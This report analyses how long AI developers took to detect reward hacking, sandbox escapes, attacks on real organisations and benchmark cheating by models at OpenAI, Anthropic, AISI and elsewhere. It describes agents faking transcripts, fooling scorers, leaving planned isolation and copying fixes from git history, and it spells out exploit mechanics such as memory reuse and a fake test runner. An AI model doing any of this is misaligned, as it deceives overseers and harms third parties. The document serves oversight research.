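### Why review fell behind in spring 2026

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic expanded its tools from a handful of monitors to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and a person had to decide on each one the review flagged. Exploits and misconfigurations began to arrive faster than staff could filter or fix them.

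The effect on delay is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose the system flags 60 environments a week and reviewers can settle 50. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic published none. The backlog grows by ten a week, so after 12 weeks it contains 120 flags, and a new flag waits

$$\frac{120}{50} = 2.4 \text{ weeks}$$

before anyone looks at it. The wait keeps growing for as long as the flags outpace the reviewers. A more sensitive monitor would shorten the time to the first signal but add to the queue, which would lengthen the time from signal to recognition. In the worst case, the total delay gets longer because the monitor got better.

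In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It uses these environments to train models for release. During the freeze, it rebuilt the underlying software and made every reward and environment conform to a common specification, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and repaired environments had to pass review again before being used in another training run.

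During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, and Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it doesn't show how many of the environments models were exploiting. Broken tasks also encourage cheating, because when a task has no honest solution, cheating is the only way to earn its reward. Anthropic has found that both impossible and exploitable tasks contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It has not published how long the flawed environments had been in use, so each could be a separate case of exploitation with an unknown delay before anyone noticed.

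### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. The company has not said how often this happened or how long those environments stayed in training.

Such mistakes are understandable if many flags really are false. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are flawed. The monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones and also, wrongly, 10% of the 900 sound ones:

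| | Flawed | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 100 | 900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 |

Half of the 180 flags are false alarms, even though the monitor correctly classifies 90% of each group, and reviewers soon learn to expect that rate. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, 18 flawed environments go back into training, in addition to the 10 the monitor missed. In this example, the reviewers let through more flawed environments than the monitor does, and a developer who tests only the monitor would not see that.

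Anthropic is making it harder to dismiss a flag, and it expects closer work with the environments' owners to reduce false alarms. Both measures are needed because stricter rules alone would slow reviewers down, and the queue was already a problem.

Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' misconduct in cybersecurity tests that summer. A model it deliberately trained on exploitable environments behaved far worse than its released models.

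### Chains of thought that reached the reward

While working on these problems, Anthropic also found that in some environments, the code that calculates the reward could read the model's chain of thought. This was a mistake in Anthropic's software rather than an exploit by a model, but it can make future exploits harder to find.

If the judge that assigns reward can read the chain of thought, training can make a chain-of-thought monitor slower to notice an exploit, or cause it to miss the exploit altogether. Suppose two rollouts special-case the same tests, and the model writes "I'll just return the expected values" in only one of them. A judge given only the code would reward both equally. A judge also given the chain of thought would probably score the rollout with the admission lower, so training would make such admissions rarer without reducing the special-casing. OpenAI's *Detecting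 misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intent.

An error that exposed the chain of thought affected about 8% of rollouts in the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The affected rollouts came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, describes an earlier, separate error of the same kind that affected fewer than 0.01% of rollouts, mostly late in training. All of those rollouts involved a simulated user who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

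The dates of the larger error are only partly known. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the system card for the preceding model, Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. If that was right, the error began with Opus 4.6. Outside testers had an early version of that model by 24 January. Its system card mentions only the smaller error, so Anthropic presumably learned of the larger one after publishing the card. It disclosed the larger error on 7 April. Anthropic therefore probably took at least a week or two to notice the error, and may have taken as long as four or five months.

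People disagree about whether the exposure changed the models. One commenter on a 2026 essay about the incident by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that it could not have mattered, because the reward in an office task depends on whether the model finished the job, so its thoughts should be irrelevant. Others replied that a judge would naturally penalise a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report partly supports the second view, since it mentions that the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them.

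The available measurements don't settle the matter. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. That drop fits the timing of the error. But Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 learned partly by imitating reasoning from earlier models and sometimes did its thinking in the answer itself, which could also explain the drop. A later comparison suggests the effect was small. The exposure affected 7.8% of rollouts for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, yet the two models did not differ significantly in their ability to complete the side task unnoticed, according to another comment on the essay. This is weak evidence, because a newer model can inherit guarded reasoning from the transcripts it imitates.

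OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake. It built a system that automatically detects when a reward has access to the chain of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found several affected models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a response to OpenAI's report, puts the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts scored by the affected judge at 1.5%. The scan found the fault in that model only after training, but the system should catch it earlier in future runs.

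OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. Judges that could see the chain of thought gave much the same rewards as judges that could not, and a measure of how well monitors can read the models' intentions stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got the same result on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the judge lowers the reward only there. The share of all rollouts involved is

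$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

or 15 in a million. (The review misprints this as ten times as many.) An effect that small would hardly show up in average rewards. But frontier training runs are so large that 15 in a million may still be enough rollouts to teach a model not to mention the goal. Redwood considered this unlikely, at perhaps 3%. If it did happen, OpenAI would have lost a warning sign without any of its measurements changing.

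### Whether a few hours of checking would have been enough

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is much more critical of Anthropic. It argues that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, by taking 100 random rollouts and looking at exactly what the reward code received. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, and would have protected Mythos Preview.

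The first part of this claim can be checked. If a share $p$ of rollouts is affected and an inspector looks at $n$ of them, chosen at random, the chance of missing the fault completely is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 8\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The same formula gives the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected example:

| Fault | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
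| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's larger error | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Anthropic's smaller error | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The last row slightly understates the number of rollouts needed, since the true share was below 0.01%. Reading 30,000 rollouts at a minute each would take 500 hours. Redwood concedes that the smaller error would have been harder to find this way, and suggests concentrating some of the checks on the end of training, when that error mostly occurred.

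For the larger error, the claim holds up well even if the inspector is careless. Someone who overlooked half of the affected examples would have only a 1.7% chance of missing all of them. But the sample has to cover the whole run. The fault was limited to three areas, so 100 rollouts drawn from coding tasks would have contained no affected examples. The inspector also has to know that the reward code's input shouldn't include the chain of thought. Redwood acknowledges this condition and suggests that miscommunication may have been part of the problem. The chain of thought had also reached the reward with an even earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

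By February 2026 at the latest, Anthropic knew from the smaller error that chains of thought could leak into the reward, and wanted to avoid this. Checking the other environments for the same leak was an obvious next step, even though the check was harder than it looks in hindsight. Redwood knew which fault to look for, while a team at Anthropic had to worry about hundreds of possible ones.

Random sampling isn't the best method here anyway. If the fault lies in an environment's code and affects every rollout from it, one rollout from each environment is enough, however rarely the environment occurs in training. The smaller error might have been within reach of such a check, since all its cases involved the same kind of request. Redwood also describes a test that needs no reader:

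1. Take a finished rollout and calculate its reward.
2. Replace the chain of thought and leave everything else as it was.
3. Calculate the reward again. If it changes by more than the judge's normal variation, the reward depends on the chain of thought.

A developer could run this check on every environment before training starts. A commenter on Redwood's essay pointed out that software companies routinely run automatic tests like this before deploying new code. Neither the commenter nor Redwood had inside information, but the commenter guessed that the safety staff and the engineers had not been talking to each other, and Redwood guessed that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for this check.

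Redwood did not present the incident as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic hardly relied on readable chains of thought to argue that Mythos Preview was safe, so protecting them had not been a top priority. Redwood was concerned about later models, for which a similar mistake could be much more harmful.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Redwood directly, but it accepted much of the criticism in its August account of the freeze. It traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its environment software, and found that other problems had developed as messy code accumulated. The new specification includes technical safeguards against accidentally exposing the chain of thought. The overhaul took about a month, while Redwood had estimated a couple of person-weeks. This doesn't show that Redwood's estimate was too low, because the overhaul covered far more than this one fault.

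## Cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, May to August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour at least three times since May. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests, the oldest from January.

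### How the agents came to exchange messages

OpenAI restricts internet access for many of the agents it trains and tests. They still need ordinary software packages, which OpenAI supplied through a shared internal server. Agents were supposed to use the server only to install software, but they could also leave files on it that other agents could read.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a first attempt to misuse the server on 8 May. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the server, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26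 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information they had shared.

Impossible tasks also played a large part in July, when the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. To pass, a model must retrieve a secret string called a flag. It is supposed to do so by using the given weakness, and passing any other way is reward exploitation.

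No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Dividing each group's share of the discussed tasks by its size gives

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

### From the first attempt to attribution

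| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the shared server |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server fail. Responders discover that someone has gained administrator control of it |
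| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to another ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

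The time from the first attempt to the first signal was about 18 days, and attribution took another 55:

$$18 + 55 = 73 \text{ days}$$

Three quarters of the delay came after someone at OpenAI had seen the behaviour. Attribution took 9 days, measured from the start of the intrusion on 11 July.

Both the start and end dates of the 73-day delay are debatable. OpenAI's list of key events includes a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April. Counting from then would lengthen the delay to 91 days, but the file alone doesn't prove that an agent was trying to get around a restriction, so 8 May is the safer start date. Responders knew by 5 July that the server was compromised, and they acted the same day. If this counts as recognition, the delay was 58 days. However, they treated it as a security fault in one server, and similar tests resumed two days later. The later end date fits better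 because OpenAI had not yet understood on 5 July what its agents were doing.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did, and had locked the agents out by 13 July, about two days after they got in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack from a combination of security signals, which it uses a language model to sort. It then had other AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Hugging Face could not tell from this analysis who was running the attacking agents. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

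### Why nobody connected the warnings

Different people saw the warnings. OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the message board in May or say whom that team told. The responders on 27 June also found the board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it, or didn't know what it meant, after the outage in July.

Each warning also looked like a more ordinary problem. The June alert was for network scanning during a test in which models are supposed to attack software. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but they may well have taken the scanning for part of the exercise. The July outage led OpenAI to a real flaw in another company's product. OpenAI reported the flaw, closed that route and rebuilt the server. But the impossible tasks remained, as did whatever the models had learned about getting around them, and agents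 were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it mostly used them to monitor its staff's use of coding agents, not training and testing. It now says that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into either its safety or its security procedures, and that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Rogero's claim that OpenAI knew nothing until the July crash relies on a talk by two OpenAI speakers at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. OpenAI's later technical report records the earlier sightings. The claim is fair for the leaders in charge of incident response, but not for the whole company. The delay has to be measured from the sighting in May, even though that sighting led to no known action.

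### What the agents were looking for at Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Its first public statement, on 21 July, also described a search for a solution to the test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the July message board. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a second model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could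 fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had not actually set up such a check. An agent could have passed by simply submitting the flag it had calculated.

The two accounts overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also found agents trying to hide how they had obtained a flag. But Wijk and colleagues' account is more specific and draws on the agents' chains of thought, so it is probably more accurate for most of the agents. The difference matters to developers because a search for copied answers may catch agents that want answers, while agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to tamper with the records being searched.

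In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had made the transcript show one command when the machine had run another. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Neither report explains the discrepancy. Both say that the agents discussed their deceptions openly in their chains of thought.

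The outside investigation had important limits:

- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later.
- The events in May and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. The dates that matter most for the detection delay therefore rest on OpenAI's word.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. They say that this cost the report nothing important, except where they noted it.
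- They couldn't run the research model that was behind about 95% of the agents involved.
- The transcripts were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

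### What past rollouts revealed about training

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of stored rollouts for similar behaviour. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model. Most of the cheating was fairly ordinary, such as looking up answers on public websites or in the code's version history.

Some cases were more serious. One agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It gained access to the hidden copy and submitted it as its own work. Another had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says the models received a positive reward in cases like these.

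In one run, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have seen little change.

OpenAI plotted these trends against training progress without calendar dates, so the tendency to look for unintended routes could have begun well before 8 May. In that case, the underlying exploit went unnoticed for at least 73 days.

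The delay probably also made the July incident more likely. The research agents that built the new message board on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available. Investigating the sighting in May could have ended that training earlier. The evidence was in the stored rollouts, but as with the goblins, OpenAI searched for it only once it knew what to look for.

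### Whether the new monitor would have been faster

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, at least ten days before OpenAI identified its agents' role.

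This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had been back on the internet since 8 July. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and it has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate or its results on exploits that nobody had seen before. Paging someone earlier might not have been enough either, since the run continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

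OpenAI's new procedure addresses that problem more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. If the teams it pages can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, this rule might have stopped the run while responders were still working out what the scanning meant.

The 30-minute goal doesn't cover the time before the monitor flags anything, so OpenAI can still meet it if an exploit runs for three months before the first flag. The goal also depends on false alarms being rare enough that staff will keep pausing expensive runs, and OpenAI has not said how many false alarms it expects.

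### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July.

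In each test, a Claude model had to find a flag in the systems of a fictional company. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. The models attacked three real organisations. Anthropic was able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the attack.

In August, while collecting material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else of similar severity.

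The January incident therefore went unnoticed for six to eight months. The earliest of the other three dates from April and went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic knows of no earlier signal in any of these cases, and once it looked, it found the first three within a day or two. Nearly all of the delay passed before anyone looked, as with the reversed reward in 2019. Anthropic explains that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those built by outsiders, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

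Anthropic's view of the cause has changed twice. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By 31 August, it suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. In simulations, a model it had deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems.

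In a later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while insisting that the site was part of a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic now attributes the model's behavior to biased reasoning and a reckless pursuit of the task.

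It found no single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in training rollouts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage it. The experiment with the 80 environments shows that reward exploitation can produce similar behaviour, but not that it did so here. The attacks probably did not help the models' scores either, since a flag hidden in a fictional company's systems would not be in a real company's database. These incidents help measure how long misconduct in tests can go unnoticed, but they are borderline cases of reward exploitation.

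There is also reason for caution about OpenAI's monitor. One of Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's three-day incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but the project's maintainer refused.

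The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, unusual data leaving a test machine triggered a security alert. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within about an hour. They therefore noticed the behaviour at most about three days after it began.

AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, much like OpenAI's on 27 June, but AISI stopped the test at once. That decision was easier in some ways because AISI had only 122 runs, compared with the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests, and because the data was leaving through an anonymity network, which is hard to mistake for normal traffic. AISI concedes that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner, and it is checking past tests for incidents it may have missed.

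Faulty tasks may have contributed here too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But in others, agents went beyond the limits even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

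## Benchmark cheating found by users and outside testers

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI used their own records to find the misconduct in their cybersecurity tests. Models also cheat on benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, where outsiders can catch them. In February 2025, users exposed a flaw in Sakana AI's scoring code within days of a product's release. A flaw in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified remained exploitable for about 13 months, partly because the scores looked normal.

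### How a flawed test can go unnoticed

A coding benchmark usually lets a model work on a task and then runs tests on the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to fool one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The original version ran the tests on the same virtual machine the model had used, after restoring the test files but not the other programs on the machine. A script that replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED" therefore got full marks without fixing anything. The new version copies the model's changes to a clean machine before testing them.

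Whether anyone notices such a flaw depends a lot on the type of score. Cheating on a pass-or-fail benchmark can look like ordinary improvement, as it did with the postage model, and the pass rate can never exceed 100%. A speed test has no such ceiling, so cheating on one can produce an implausible result.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI released its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system used language models to write many versions of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and kept the versions that scored best. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes Sakana's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library.

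For some operations, a speed-up that large is physically impossible. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic steps. A chip that can do at most 100 trillion steps per second needs at least

$$\frac{2 \times 4096^3}{10^{14}} \approx 0.0014 \text{ seconds}$$

If the standard kernel takes 0.002 seconds, no kernel that does the full calculation can be more than about 1.5 times faster. (These times are invented.)

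As mentioned earlier, one of Sakana's kernels reused memory that already contained the correct answer. This kind of exploit works roughly as follows:

1. The scoring code runs the standard kernel, stores its answer in memory, and then releases that memory.
2. The new kernel requests space for its own answer and gets the same block, which still contains the old one.
3. The new kernel does little or nothing, so it finishes almost instantly.
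4. The scoring code compares the two answers and finds that they match.

Users found the problem by running the published kernels themselves. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of collected notes, reproduces Sakana's correction, in which the company thanks a user called @main_horse. Sakana wrote that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Both that page and *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* record that the company had made its scoring code more robust, was revising its paper and results, and apologised for the oversight.

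Import AI's 24 February issue quotes the correction, so Sakana recognised the exploit within four days of release. The notes page also includes a critic's post from 21 February, so the company was being criticised within about a day. The full detection delay is longer, because the system found the exploit while writing kernels before the release, on a date Sakana has not published.

### Later fixes left in SWE-bench Verified

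SWE-bench, published in October 2023, takes real bugs from public software projects. Each task resets a project to the version just before a bug was fixed, and the model has to fix the bug. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked. The developers looked for suitable tests and clear descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, but not for ways to cheat.

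Most software projects record their changes with a tool called Git, which saves each change as a commit. Resetting a project to an earlier version does not delete the later commits. The SWE-bench team had code that was supposed to remove them, but it left some behind. A model could list all commits, search for one that mentioned the bug, and copy its contents.

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on the project's GitHub page that models were doing this. In the earliest known example, Claude 4 Sonnet looked up the fix for a bug in the testing tool pytest. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, so the known exploit went unnoticed for at most about three and a half months. Earlier models may also have used the flaw, since the first search of old rollouts was quick. In that case, the delay could be as long as 13 months.

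The team began releasing repaired copies of the tasks the same month. They wrote that they had read many rollouts before, and that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, in a small fraction of tasks.

A later check partly supports them. In a SWE-bench (2025) blog post of 19 November, a team member described a script that compares each submitted solution with the original fix, ignoring comments. On average, 6.7% of a submission's solutions on SWE-bench Verified contained the original fix word for word, and the highest share was 13%. One submission seemed to match on 78.7%, but its file included answers to 1,736 tasks outside the benchmark's 500. On those 500 tasks, the share was 3.2%.

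So wholesale copying was not common, but the check can't rule out milder cheating. A short fix can match by coincidence, and a fix that the model read and reworded won't match at all. The team planned to question submissions with a match rate above 20%, and a model that copied fixes on one task in ten could easily stay below that.

The repair was slow to reach other users and benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro, published the same month as Kahn's report, had the same flaw, which users reported in 2025 and again in 2026. The SWE-bench team had to do a further clean-up in early 2026, and the coding company Cursor was still using unrepaired copies of the tasks when it published an audit that June.

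### METR's tests of o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published on 5 June 2025, mostly concerns OpenAI's model o3. Before o3's release, METR tested an early version on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, which consists mainly of software tasks, many of them pass-or-fail, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

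METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different software. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, but its program searched the scoring code's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 said no all 10 times.

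METR used two methods to find cheating. On RE-Bench, staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs. In three groups of tasks where they found cheating this way, they read every run and found many more cases, because most failed attempts to cheat don't raise the score. On HCAST, where the top score is 1, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the outputs and flag suspect ones for staff to check. Both methods produced many false alarms.

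METR also tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looking for high scores found three cheating runs and the monitor found four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the true number would be

$$N \approx \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

The two methods together found five cases of cheating, so they probably missed at least one. That estimate is too low because both methods find obvious cheating more easily, and it is based on very few cases. METR thinks it may have missed a significant amount.

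Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR asked o3 to speed up a training script 20 times with each of several prompts, and Rogero reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt, 14 when told not to reward hack, and 19 when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

METR saw the behaviour before OpenAI released o3 to the public. It is not known when the behaviour began in training or when OpenAI's staff first noticed it.

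### Cursor's audit and the reliability of its judge

On 25 June 2026, Cursor published an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how another model read 731 rollouts and judged whether Opus had retrieved a known fix. The judge saw the task and the full rollout but not whether the solution had passed, so it couldn't treat success as evidence of cheating. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all rollouts and in the Git history in 9%.

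Jain does not report any comparison between the judge and human reviewers. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, made such a comparison for a similar task, using a panel of three models that decided by majority vote. Humans agreed with the panel on 87.8% of rollouts about whether a model had tried to cheat, and on 82.3% about whether it had succeeded. If Cursor's judge was wrong on 17.7% of the successful solutions, and all its errors went in one direction, the true share would be between

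$$63\% - 17.7\% \approx 45\% \quad \text{and} \quad 63\% + 17.7\% \approx 81\%$$

Agreement was higher, at 93%, when models had web access and no instruction against cheating, the condition closest to Cursor's setup. That would narrow the range to 56–70%. Even at the low end, Opus would have retrieved nearly half of its successful solutions. *EvilGenie* (2025), another cheating benchmark, likewise found a model judge effective in unambiguous cases, and downloading the original fix is usually unambiguous.

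Cursor also ran the benchmark again with the Git history removed and web access restricted, a test that doesn't depend on the judge. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of about 103 tasks. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its original successes, or about 401 tasks, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those without it. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with an unnamed leading model. It had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked the site. Cheating therefore raised Opus's score by much less than the 63% figure might suggest.

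The figure also depends on the setup. Jain notes that models cheated more when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested the same Opus 4.8 on 20 hard tasks, found essentially no attempts to retrieve a fix, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That seems too optimistic given Cursor's results. Gui blocked the network and asked models only to read the code and propose a plan, so they may have had less reason to cheat.

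### What outsiders need

| Case | What looked wrong in the scores | What people could inspect | Time until the cheating came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana's kernels | Speed-ups of up to 100 times | Runnable code | At most 4 days after release |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nothing | Published rollouts | At most 3.5 months after the release of Claude 4 Sonnet |
| METR's tests of o3 | Very high scores on RE-Bench, nothing on HCAST | METR's own rollouts | Before release |
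| Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 | Nothing obvious | Cursor's own rollouts | About 4 weeks after release |

A surprising score gave Sakana's users a reason to look, and runnable code let them check quickly. Anyone could download the SWE-bench rollouts, but they were in cloud storage and nobody had a strong reason to read them. In response to the leak, the team planned a website where people could browse and search them.

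Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend in 2026. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so on Monday morning staff suspected cheating, and they soon traced it to the Git history. Users had reported this flaw the year before, but Poolside found it only when the score became implausible.

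A score on a pass-or-fail benchmark can also be implausibly high if some of the tasks are nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not reliably solve. In 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, flaws in the tests or descriptions made an honest solution extremely difficult or impossible. These tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a score well above 84% would suggest that a model had seen the answers, either during the test or in its training data. Benchmark designers could deliberately include such tasks to detect cheating.

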